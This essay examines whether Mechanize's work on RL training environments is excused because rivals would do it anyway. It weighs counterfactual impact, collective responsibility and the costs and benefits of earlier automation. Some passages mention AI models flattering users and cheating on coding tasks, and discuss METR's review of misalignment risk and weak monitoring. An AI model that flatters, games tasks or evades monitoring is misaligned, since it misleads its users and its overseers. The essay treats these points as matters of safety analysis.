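William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, defended a different use of replaceability in a 2014 paper on choosing a career. He argued that someone who takes a well-paid job in a morally doubtful industry may do little harm, because another applicant would have done much the same work. He also argued that taking the job does a lot of good if the person who takes it gives away much of the salary and the other applicant would have kept it.

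The argument works because somebody else would do the harmful work anyway, but the other applicant would not have made the donations. MacAskill himself became more cautious about harmful jobs, and in 2017 he and Benjamin Todd advised against taking them in the vast majority of cases.

Mechanize's founders expect to do good by bringing full automation forward, while their critics fear that the earlier date will cause harm. If rivals would have achieved full automation just as soon without Mechanize, the company is responsible for neither the good nor the harm. The founders could still give away their profits, but that would be a reason to earn money in any job that someone else would otherwise do, not a reason to work on automation in particular.

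### Why a small effect does not help the founders

The point can be made exact. Suppose that a company's work would bring full automation forward by *g* days if nobody else could replace it, and that others would in fact do a share *r* of that work if the company abstained. The company's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what happens if it acts and what would have happened otherwise, is then

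d = (1 − r) × g

days. If *g* is 20 and *r* is 90%, *d* is 2.

Let *b* be the good done by one extra day of full automation. Let *c* be the harm done by one extra day of it, such as lost wages, and *p* the harm of having one day less to prepare. Bringing the date forward by *d* days then does *bd* of good and (*c* + *p*)*d* of harm, which leaves

(b − c − p) × d.

Every term is multiplied by *d*, so a small *d* makes the total small but cannot turn a loss into a gain or change the ratio of good to harm.

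The table uses *g* = 20 days and purely illustrative figures of $10 billion in benefits and $6 billion in harm per day.

| Replaceability (*r*) | Days brought forward (*d*) | Good | Harm | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | $200 billion | $120 billion | $80 billion |
| 90% | 2 | $20 billion | $12 billion | $8 billion |
| 99% | 0.2 | $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 100% | 0 | none | none | none |

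If each day did $14 billion of harm instead, a company with 90% replaceability would leave the world $8 billion worse off. Without replaceability, the loss would be $80 billion. The difference is some comfort to an engineer who fears the harm, but not to one who joined the company to do good.

Mechanize's founders cannot consistently tell critics that the company hardly matters and tell recruits that it will bring enormous benefits sooner. If the company speeds up automation enough to bring large benefits, it also speeds it up enough to cause whatever harm comes from automating work earlier.

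#### The one way out

Hastening full automation does little harm and much good only if *c* and *p* are both close to zero. Both would be if automation caused the same fixed amount of harm whenever it came. For example, if the disruption cost the world $50 trillion whether automation came in 2035 or 2045, and there was no lasting harm afterwards, a company that brought it forward would not add to that cost, and people would get the benefits sooner.

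But this assumes that ten more years to prepare would not help governments set up new sources of income for people without jobs, or help researchers make the machines safer. The founders would have to defend that assumption directly, because the inevitability of full automation doesn't support it.

The value of a day may also vary. The last few days before a parliament passes a law on AI might be worth more than a month ten years earlier. This makes *p* harder to estimate, but it is no reason to think that a small *d* removes the harm but not the benefit.

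#### How small is two days?

A difference of two days may also matter more than it seems. By the founders' estimate, the world's wages come to about $164 billion a day. If full automation ended wages, bringing it forward by two days would cost workers about $330 billion. Other people might gain more than that, but the harm to workers would still be large, even over so short a time.

The two days could also be an average. Perhaps there is a 99% chance that rivals would fully replace Mechanize and a 1% chance that its absence would delay full automation by 200 days, because it would have found a method that nobody else would have found for a long time. The expected delay is still two days. People looking back would then very probably conclude, correctly, that the company had made no difference, but founding it would still have been a gamble with large stakes.

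### Responsibility when everyone is replaceable

Someone might accept all this and still object to counting only the difference each company makes. In a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans for lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. In the second, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but now each bandit can say that nobody would notice the loss of one bean.

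Glover concluded that people should count their share of a harm even when that share is too small to notice. He took more seriously the excuse that someone else will cause the harm anyway, because in that case refusing may leave the victims no better off. But he warned that people who rely on this excuse often forget side effects, such as how refusing might influence others.

Derek Parfit took up the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act that harms nobody on its own may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

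RL environments could work in the same way. Suppose that 35 companies each do work that would bring full automation forward by 20 days, and that if any one of them stopped, the other 34 would do 90% of its work. Each company can say that it makes a difference of only two days, which adds up to 70 days for all 35. But if all 35 stopped and nobody else took over, full automation would come 700 days later, so the companies' separate estimates leave out 630 days of their combined effect.

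A law that stopped all 35 companies at once would leave none of them to take over the others' work, so the fact that each company can be replaced is not an argument against such a law. An executive who says "if we don't, someone else will" gives a reason not to stop alone, and perhaps a reason to support a rule that would stop everyone.

Parfit's principle does not show that Mechanize is doing anything wrong. It condemns an act only if the whole set of acts does harm, and the founders believe that the work of the 35 companies will do much more good than harm. If they are right, the companies can share the credit, just as they would share the blame if the work did harm. People rightly praise a firefighter who carries a child out of a burning house even if a colleague was ready to do it.

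Drago accuses the founders of using inevitability to escape blame. The essay doesn't quite do this, because it defends the result as desirable rather than excusing it. But an engineer with doubts about the result could easily use the essay as an excuse, and the bandits and the gunmen show why this would be a poor defence. Being replaceable may reduce the harm an engineer adds, but it doesn't change what the engineer is taking part in.

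### How easily could others replace Mechanize?

#### A crowded market

In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that sold RL environments. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. Some made copies of food delivery websites, at about $20,000 each, so that AI agents could practise placing orders. Mechanize was among those specialising in software engineering, where demand was highest.

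Others had entered the market at about the same time as Mechanize or earlier. In March 2026 the head of Deeptune, a rival in New York, said his company had built the first such environment a bit over a year before (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A to build ‘training gyms’*). Deeptune simulates the work of accountants, customer support staff and engineers, and says it has built hundreds of environments for leading laboratories. The recruitment and data company Mercor bought Deeptune in July (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

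New sellers of simulated jobs have continued to raise money even after Google hired Mechanize's chief executive. In October a start-up called Plato raised $16 million to build them, and its backers included Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

The largest customers are also trying not to depend on any one seller. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen companies and probably wants environments to become a commodity that many companies sell at a low price. OpenAI is building its own team to produce training data.

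Laboratories can also produce many coding tasks automatically. One method that Kourabi and Patel describe starts with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. A program keeps only changes that come with tests, has a language model work out how to install the software, and then runs the tests. At least one test must fail before the change and pass after it, so the tests can serve as the environment's grader. The method yields 21,336 usable tasks. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model.

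These tasks are probably a poor replacement for Mechanize's best ones. Correcting a known fault in a public project is much narrower than the long and varied work that Mechanize tries to simulate. Kourabi and Patel found large differences in quality between sellers, and believe that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just to get private code for new environments. Laboratories would have little reason to do that if they could easily get good material elsewhere.

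#### What sets the replacement rate

Economics gives a way to estimate *r*. If a seller leaves the market, the price of environments rises. The higher price encourages other sellers to produce more, but it also leads laboratories to buy less. The share of the lost output that others replace is

r = s / (s + e),

where *s* is the percentage by which other sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and *e* is the percentage by which laboratories cut their purchases. For *r* to be 90%, supply must respond nine times as strongly as demand.

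A somewhat higher price for training environments would probably not put many laboratories off. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) estimated that OpenAI would spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion, and considered it reasonable for such companies to spend a twentieth of their money on environments. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Running a model through one hard programming task enough times for it to learn might cost $10 to $1,000 in computing power, and a laboratory can use the same environment to train several models.

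Supply is harder to judge. A company can fairly quickly hire more developers to copy websites, but few engineers can build good environments for long software projects. If those engineers are already busy, a higher price mostly raises their pay, and *s* is low for some time. Replaceability is therefore probably high for simple environments and lower for the kind Mechanize makes. It should rise as more people learn the work.

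The same reasoning applies to anyone who answers the founders' job advertisement. An engineer who leaves a competitor to join Mechanize moves work from one company to another, so the date of full automation hardly changes, but one who would otherwise have written hospital software adds a skilled person to the field. 80,000 Hours, the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded with Todd, later said it had overemphasized replaceability, partly because people who take jobs do add to the number of workers in a field.

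#### Are better environments part of the trend already?

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, gives another reason to think that Mechanize is replaceable. In 2025 it doubted that AI's abilities would jump suddenly once laboratories obtained good environments, as some people expected. It argued that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress since late 2024, and that steady progress in AI consists of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. It therefore expected future improvements in environments to continue the existing trend rather than push progress above it.

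The improvements can still matter. Redwood argues that progress would slow without them, much as Chrysippus would say that a patient's recovery depends on the doctor. A forecaster who extrapolates a linear trend is assuming that people like Mechanize's founders will keep doing this work.

But Redwood also suggests that the money and effort spent on environments would otherwise go to projects that are not much worse. If so, a laboratory that couldn't buy good environments would spend the money on something else and lose only the difference in value between the two. Even the whole group of 35 companies would then be partly replaceable, and stopping them all would delay progress by less than the 700 days in the example.

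Redwood wrote this before AI's scores on the Remote Labor Index rose steeply, so progress may have been faster than the trend Redwood had in mind. If environments caused much of that rise, they matter more than Redwood expected, but no public evidence separates their effect from that of larger models and more computing power.

### What Google paid for

Some people might take Mechanize's price as a better guide to its importance. In April 2026 the company raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. By August, Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026). Google planned to hire some of Mechanize's roughly 35 employees and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, which would leave Mechanize free to license it to others.

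Sina reported on 12 September that Google had completed the deal. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August, and Mechanize was expected to continue its other business under a new chief executive. The final price is still unconfirmed. Sina said the financial terms were public, but the only sum it gave for the deal was the $1.5 billion from the earlier talks.

The price under discussion came to about $43 million for each Mechanize employee, including those Google did not plan to hire. This suggests that Google did not think it could easily find the same skills elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reported that in May Google had agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license the technology of another start-up, Contextual AI, and hire more than 20 of its researchers. That is less than $5 million for each researcher. The two deals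 covered different skills and technology, but the difference in price is some evidence that replacing Mechanize's team would take time.

#### Why the price says little about the date

Google had a strong reason to pay even if the deal would not bring full automation any closer. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reports that people in the industry generally considered Google's coding agents worse than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The deal would help Google catch up with abilities that the leading laboratories already had. If better agents shifted $2 billion a year in profit from those two rivals to Google, it would recover the $1.5 billion within a year, even though the three companies' combined profit would not rise.

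Catching up might still affect when full automation arrives. With its enormous computing resources, Google could draw level and later move ahead, or its rivals might work faster in response. But the price doesn't show how much Google expected either effect, because a company may pay a fortune to gain on its rivals even if the field as a whole moves no faster.

The sale price could also understate Mechanize's effect. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. If Mechanize found better ways to train models and every laboratory copied them, the price could greatly understate its effect on the date of full automation. Investors may also have overestimated the company, as they often do in a boom. Since the price could be wrong in either direction, it is weak evidence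 of how much Mechanize hastened automation.

### A rough size for Mechanize's effect

A rough estimate is still possible. Suppose RL environments account for some share of a year's progress in AI, and Mechanize contributes some share of their value. Multiplying 365 days by both shares gives *g* for one year of the company's work, and multiplying *g* by (1 − *r*) gives *d*.

The middle case in the table assumes that environments cause 20% of progress, which fits Redwood's view that they matter a great deal but are probably not the most important factor. It attributes 5% of the environments' value to Mechanize, because Mechanize's 35 people would be about 5% of the total staff if 35 sellers employed almost 20 people each. The other cases are deliberately far apart, and every figure is a guess.

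| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress that comes from environments | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Mechanize's share of their value | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Replaceability (*r*) | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Full automation comes sooner by (*d*) | 53 minutes | 9 hours | 15 days |
| World wages over that time | $6 billion | $60 billion | $2.4 trillion |

The calculation assumes that each day saved in AI research brings full automation forward by one day. If employers and regulators take decades to adopt the machines, a nine-hour gain in research may disappear. The gain could also grow, because Mechanize chose to start with software engineering, and models that write better software can speed up the research that produces the next models.

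## What is gained and lost if automation comes sooner

By the middle estimate, a year of Mechanize's work brings full automation forward by nine hours. About 60,000 people die around the world in that time. Matthew Barnett wants full automation sooner mainly because he believes the medical advances it brings would save people like them, and he may well be right. But an earlier date also leaves nine fewer hours for the people who are trying to make AI safe and to settle who will share in its benefits. The case for hurrying depends mostly on what they would have done with that time, which step 5 of the argument, that full automation is good on balance, does not cover.

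### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett explained his reasons most fully in January 2026. He thinks AI will bring faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider choice of products to the billions of people now alive. He argued that if AI were delayed by ten years, nearly a billion people it might have saved would die of disease and old age. At the present rate of about 60 million deaths a year, the total would be closer to 600 million.

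Barnett doubts the reply that medical AI could go ahead while general-purpose agents wait. He points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because scanners depend on other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that research alone would not have built. He expects cures for cancer and ageing to need general agents that can do many kinds of work. Those agents are dangerous for the same reason that they are useful, so he sees no way to remove the danger and keep the benefit. This is a serious objection to Drago's hope for powerful narrow tools. It also suggests that the cures will arrive some years after the agents, once people have built the factories and run the trials.

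Barnett also rejects caution as a general rule. He sees no reason to think that Britain should have industrialised more slowly, and he warns that governments could enforce a pause only by coercing people and restricting their freedom to innovate. The objection about coercion counts against a compulsory pause, but it has no bearing on an engineer's decision about whether to join Mechanize, because turning down a job involves no coercion.

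### People who do not exist yet

The argument for delay that Barnett most wants to answer comes from Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom estimated that the galaxies within reach could support at least 10^23 human lives. Every year before people settle them wastes some of that potential, but the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste almost none of it compared with extinction, which would waste all of it. If a settled universe would last a billion years, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

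Barnett replies that nobody reasons this way about anything else. Experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over thirty years, and no country would accept a terrible war because of its expected benefits a billion years later. He concludes that people should give most weight to effects they can predict. This is a good reason to ignore most claims about the distant future, but the long-term effects of extinction are unusually easy to predict because extinction is permanent. It is harder to predict whether a delay would make extinction less likely, which depends on events in the next few decades.

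Barnett also argues that Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid might leave a lifeless planet, but an AI that killed everyone would presumably survive and might settle the galaxies itself. Barnett would regard this as a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not as the loss of 10^23 lives. Some critics answer that AI might have no experiences, in which case its civilisation would have no value. Barnett thinks they have no grounds for assuming that only biological minds matter. He also thinks an AI civilisation might be worth more than a human one.

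He can leave future lives out of the calculation only if the two civilisations are worth about the same on average. If there were a 10% chance that the AI civilisation would be worth nothing, and no chance that it would be worth more than ours, the expected loss would still be a tenth of an astronomical number. Neither side has much evidence about such probabilities, so the value of the far future remains uncertain.

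In *On the value of advancing progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) showed that even if progress makes life better, the value of speeding everything up depends on how humanity ends. Ord considers a burst of progress that makes every future year arrive one year early. If an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, people skip a year at today's standard and gain an extra year at the end, when life is at its best. If a technology will end humanity as soon as people reach it, the end also arrives a year early, and the only change is that history is one year shorter.

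People alive today will die of old age at roughly the same time however fast technology advances, so they gain if cures come sooner. But if AI causes a catastrophe, hastening AI would bring that sooner too. Ord concludes that people know too little about the link between progress and extinction to rely on the usual case for speeding up progress, and suggests advancing some kinds of progress relative to others instead.

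### How much safety must a year buy?

Suppose that full automation would end all deaths from the day it arrived, and that we count only people now alive. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 0.73%, die each year. Delaying automation by a year would therefore reduce expected deaths if the delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.73 percentage points.

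The figure is slightly lower if the danger is already high, because people who die while waiting lose only the chance that automation would have gone well. If *h* is the share who die during the delay and *P* is the chance of catastrophe without it, the delay must lower that chance by more than

h(1 − P) / (1 − h).

With *P* at 20%, the break-even is 0.59 points. With *P* at 50%, it is 0.37.

Other assumptions matter more. Each row in the table changes one of them and ignores the small correction for *P*.

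| Assumption | Fall in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Automation ends all deaths | 0.73 points |
| It ends half of them | 0.37 points |
| It ends a tenth of them | 0.07 points |
| It gives everyone 20 more years on top of an average of 40 | 0.24 points |
| A year's delay to automation holds up cures by only three months | 0.18 points |
| People born in the next 1,000 years also count | 0.04 points |
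| 10^23 future people also count | Less than a trillionth of a point |

The fourth row measures losses in years of life. Someone who dies just before the cures arrive loses 20 years, while someone killed in a catastrophe loses 60, so the break-even falls by two thirds. The sixth row is based on an assumed 130 million births a year.

A lag between automation and its benefits doesn't necessarily make delay less harmful. If cures always reach patients fifteen years after automation, delaying automation by a year still means one more year of deaths. The break-even falls only if something other than AI limits how quickly the benefits arrive. For example, suppose doctors must follow patients for ten years to learn whether a treatment for ageing works. If they can start some of those trials before full automation, delaying automation by a year may delay the treatment by much less.

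Barnett's examples are consistent with this arithmetic. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one. A decade's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about seven points. So he and many of his critics could use the same formula and disagree only about the inputs.

He has also suggested that speed makes sense for anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15%. But the case for waiting depends on how much delay would reduce that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 4% and thinks a year's work would halve it should wait, while someone who puts it at 40% and thinks nobody can reduce it should not wait.

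### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), over twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, this time counting only people now alive. He rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient may reasonably accept the dangerous operation or wait, though not too long, for a better surgeon.

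His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that successful AI would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

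The 97% figure mainly shows how misleading an average can be, and Bostrom does not recommend taking that risk. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would pass the same test, because the three survivors would each live 1,400 years and bring the average to 42 years. The limit also depends heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit falls to about 44%.

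This model is of little use to Mechanize's founders in any case. They think full automation is inevitable, so they cannot treat never having it as an alternative to having it now. They need a reason to prefer an earlier date to a later one.

#### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model deals with dates. It assumes that a fixed share of people die each year before the launch, and that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining danger each year. The best moment to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. These are some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

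| Share of the danger that safety work removes each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delaying automation for a long time makes sense when the danger is high and safety work reduces it slowly but steadily. A short delay is enough if safety work goes very fast, and there is no benefit to waiting if safety work achieves nothing.

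However, Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. To match an average of 40 remaining years, he sets the death rate at one in 40 each year, or 2.5%. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people now alive are young enough that few of them will die in the next decade. If the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of the danger each year, the best delay under his formula is eight months. At the real death rate of 0.73%, it is more than eleven years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but even at 1% a year the best delay is over eight and a half years. The paper's main results therefore favour a shorter delay than its own reasoning supports.

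Bostrom then lets the pace of safety work vary. Before the most capable systems exist, researchers can study only their weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of progress that fades after a year or so. In many versions of this model the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to full use.

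This supports only half of what the founders want. Mechanize sells the means of making AI more capable, and in Bostrom's model it is often best to do that quickly. But full automation means putting AI to work in every job, and he would most like people to be able to slow down at that stage. He also warns that pauses can go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects, developers might move to countries with fewer rules, or chips and methods might keep improving during the pause and make AI advance explosively when it ends. He says that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

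#### Who would choose to hurry

The best launch date differs from person to person. Bostrom argues that old, ill or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories recommend, therefore favours an earlier launch.

People may not see their own interests this way. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who was 58 when he responded to Bostrom's paper, nevertheless called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and said he might die in an AI catastrophe before he was 65 (Häggström 2026, *full speed ahead*). Bostrom allows for such disagreement, since people differ about how dangerous AI is and many care what happens to their grandchildren. A grandmother with ten years to live might gladly give up her own chance of a cure to improve the odds for a child who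 could live another eighty years.

#### What growth alone is worth

Barnett expects prosperity as well as better medicine, but extra income justifies much less risk than better medicine does. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asked how long people should use a hypothetical AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction in each year of use.

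How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to their well-being, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, at a rate many economists consider realistic, they should stop after four or five years, with a risk of about 4%.

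As Bostrom notes, people in Jones's model tolerate far more danger if AI also lowers death rates. A tenth car adds little to a rich person's life, but another healthy year may be worth as much as the one before. The case for hastening automation therefore rests mainly on medicine, and doubts about future cures weaken it much more than doubts about growth.

### Would extra time make AI safer?

Barnett believes that the risk of AI killing everyone is very low and that a pause would barely reduce it. The first belief makes the second easier to defend. If the risk is 1%, a year's work must remove nearly three-quarters of it to break even. If the risk is 5%, the median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent disaster in Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the work must remove about a seventh of it. If the risk is 20%, the work must remove only about 3% of the risk.

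#### Learning by building

The founders gave their reasons in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods will produce AI with alien goals, and that engineers will get only one try at making superintelligence safe because a failure would kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues reply that almost all technologies become safe through use. Engineers sold cars and aeroplanes, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. OpenAI did the same with its language models, which became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 although nobody found a general solution.

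They also deny that AI will jump from harmless to unstoppable. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can still correct mistakes. They observe that the known failures cited as evidence of alien goals look rather human, such as chatbots flattering users, cheating on coding tasks and, in one case, praising Hitler.

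One reader of the essay replied that human goals would not be reassuring, since a superintelligent person with selfish aims could also be a disaster. Another objected that an argument about future systems can be sound even if present systems cannot yet provide the evidence. Both replies are fair, but neither shows that the danger is large. The founders are right that Yudkowsky and Soares claim near-certainty on thin evidence.

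But learning by building takes time. Suppose it takes six months to release a model, discover its faults and correct them. Developers could do this 16 times if AI takes eight years to go from today's abilities to superhuman ones, but only four times if it takes two years. AI might speed up the corrections too, but the founders would need to show that it would speed them up at least as much as it speeds up everything else. Otherwise, their own account of how technologies become safe is a reason to go more slowly.

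The history of aviation also includes pauses. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in early 1954, airlines stopped flying the model. Investigators found that repeated pressure changes had cracked the cabin's metal, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958. Engineers learned from building the aircraft, as the founders say, but the aircraft also stayed on the ground until they understood what was wrong.

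#### What the latest evidence shows

Barnett relies heavily on the good behaviour of current models. He thinks they act ethically in the vast majority of conversations, and he sees no evidence that this is a deception. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was that Anthropic was right.

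METR's reasons for thinking the risk was low should worry anyone who wants to speed up AI. The main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough, and METR gave less credit to safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

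If today's models are safe only because their abilities are limited, making them more capable removes that protection. Their good behaviour so far is then weak evidence about the models that would carry out full automation. Extra time is useful only if developers have important safety work left to do. METR's review shows that they do, though it covers a single company and is not evidence that the more capable models will be dangerous. OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 suggest that developers can do some of this work quickly, but a few weeks of security work may reveal little about the harder problem of giving AI the right goals.

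#### How near the danger is

Zvi Mowshowitz argued when Mechanize launched that if superintelligence is near, automating ordinary work leaves less time to prepare for it and makes a good outcome less likely. Each year of preparation is more valuable if superhuman AI arrives around 2028, as some forecasts now predict, than if it arrives in 2045. Bringing its arrival forward from 2045 to 2044 would take away about one-twentieth of the remaining time, while bringing it forward from 2028 to 2027 would take away most of it, and people would likely have to abandon some of the most important tasks. Nearer dates also bring the cures nearer, as the founders can reply, but getting the cures a year sooner would save no more people in 2028 than in 2045.

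### Hurrying what is bound to happen

The founders could accept all this and still say that preparation makes little difference to something inevitable. One critic of their essay replied that a car travelling at 60 miles an hour is bound to stop, but its passengers will care whether it brakes or hits a wall.

keller makes the same point from history. Britain could not have held its empire for ever, because the cost of governing distant countries was too high for so small a country. Yet Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, the United States did so quickly by war, and India's independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. keller holds that speeding up automation increases every risk in the transition, because society has less time to plan and adapt.

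The United States broke away quickly and prospered, so these cases don't show that slower is always better. But India comes close to a case of hastening the inevitable. In February 1947 the British government promised to leave by June 1948. Lord Mountbatten, the last viceroy, brought the date forward to August 1947, and a British lawyer who had never visited India had about five weeks to draw the new borders. Historians still disagree about whether ten more months would have saved lives or let the violence spread further. That depends on how officials would have used the time, and knowing that independence was coming anyway doesn't settle it.

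keller does not think delay is free. He writes that he cares about the children who will die because of it, and he wants to speed up technologies that save lives, such as self-driving cars. His complaint is that the founders should argue openly that an earlier date is worth the extra risk, instead of presenting themselves as people whom the current carries along.

### Who would receive the gains

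The break-even calculation assumed that everyone would share in the benefits. There is reason to doubt this, because many people don't receive the medicine that already exists. Nearly five million children under five died in 2023, most of them from causes that doctors already know how to prevent or treat. Automation could make treatment much cheaper, but people with no income might still not receive it.

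#### Wages

Barnett himself has predicted that many people could lose their income. In an article that Drago quotes, he estimated a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive, within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100 years.

Barnett argues that if a machine can do any job and costs $1 an hour to run, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. As machines multiply, land, energy and other things that investment cannot easily expand become scarce, so each additional worker produces less and pay falls further. Wages can fall too low to feed a person, because machines do not need to eat and can still be worth running at that rate. Technical progress raises wages by making each hour of work more productive. Barnett thinks it might hold wages up for a time but will probably slow down in the long run.

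#### Living without wages

Barnett and his co-founders expect people to live on government payments, investments and charity rather than starve. Barnett also expects some support from relatives and from a few jobs, such as childcare, for which customers may prefer a person. The founders point out that rich countries already redistribute vast amounts of income, although wealthy people would gain by stopping it. They infer that the wealthy have less political power than critics suppose, and that the wealth from full automation will be widely shared.

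There would be enough to share. The world now produces about $110 trillion of goods and services a year. If output grew tenfold, a 10% tax would raise as much as the world produces today, or more than $13,000 for every person alive. But governments tax mainly within their own borders. If most of the machines and their owners were in the United States and China, a worker in Bangladesh who lost a job would depend on the generosity of foreign governments. Investments would not help most such workers either, because the poorer half of the world's people own only about 2% of its wealth.

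#### Whether citizens would keep their power

Drago thinks the founders have misread why governments share wealth. States that get their income from oil or minerals do not need productive citizens, and he argues that most such states let a small elite take the profits while other people suffer. The founders cite Qatar as a success, but Drago calls it an exception and says such exceptions tend to occur where citizens can credibly threaten the state. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from its citizens.

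This exposes a weakness in the founders' evidence. Today's welfare states grew up in countries whose governments needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Their history shows that the rich cannot easily abolish redistribution while governments depend on ordinary people, but it does not show what would happen once that dependence ended. One critic of the essay thinks the need for soldiers mattered most, because mass armies gave ordinary people power that their labour alone never gave them. Others reply that modern armies could already crush most uprisings, but that economic interests and custom restrain them.

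Oil states are an imperfect guide to automated ones. Researchers disagree about how much oil damages government, and some states with little democracy have spent generously on their citizens. Norway supports the founders' argument better than Qatar does, because it shares its oil wealth through a public fund and remains a democracy. But Norway had free elections and an honest civil service long before it found oil in 1969. If the same holds for automation, countries would do best to decide who owns the machines and who gets an income from them while workers still have bargaining power.

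Barnett acknowledges part of the danger, writing that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that advanced AI could then make human lives worse. But he thinks that if people handed power to AI systems peacefully, through law and trade, the result would probably be good or at least neutral.

The break-even calculation should count a lasting loss of income or political rights as well as death. Suppose that being permanently poor and powerless is half as bad for a person as dying. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of that outcome for everyone by about 1.5 percentage points, even if it did nothing to prevent extinction. Parliaments can do more in a year about this risk than about the goals of a superintelligence, because they already know how to write tax laws and set up public funds. But they might waste the year, as many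 have wasted years of warning about climate change.

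## How rivals respond when one developer speeds up

The estimate that a year of Mechanize's work brings full automation forward by nine hours assumes that other companies would do most of that work if Mechanize stopped, but it accounts for no other reaction from them. A company that sees a rival speed up may also speed up, and it may save time by testing its products less.

Google appears to have moved faster and accepted more risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's management declared a "code red" and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, said of Google that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance".

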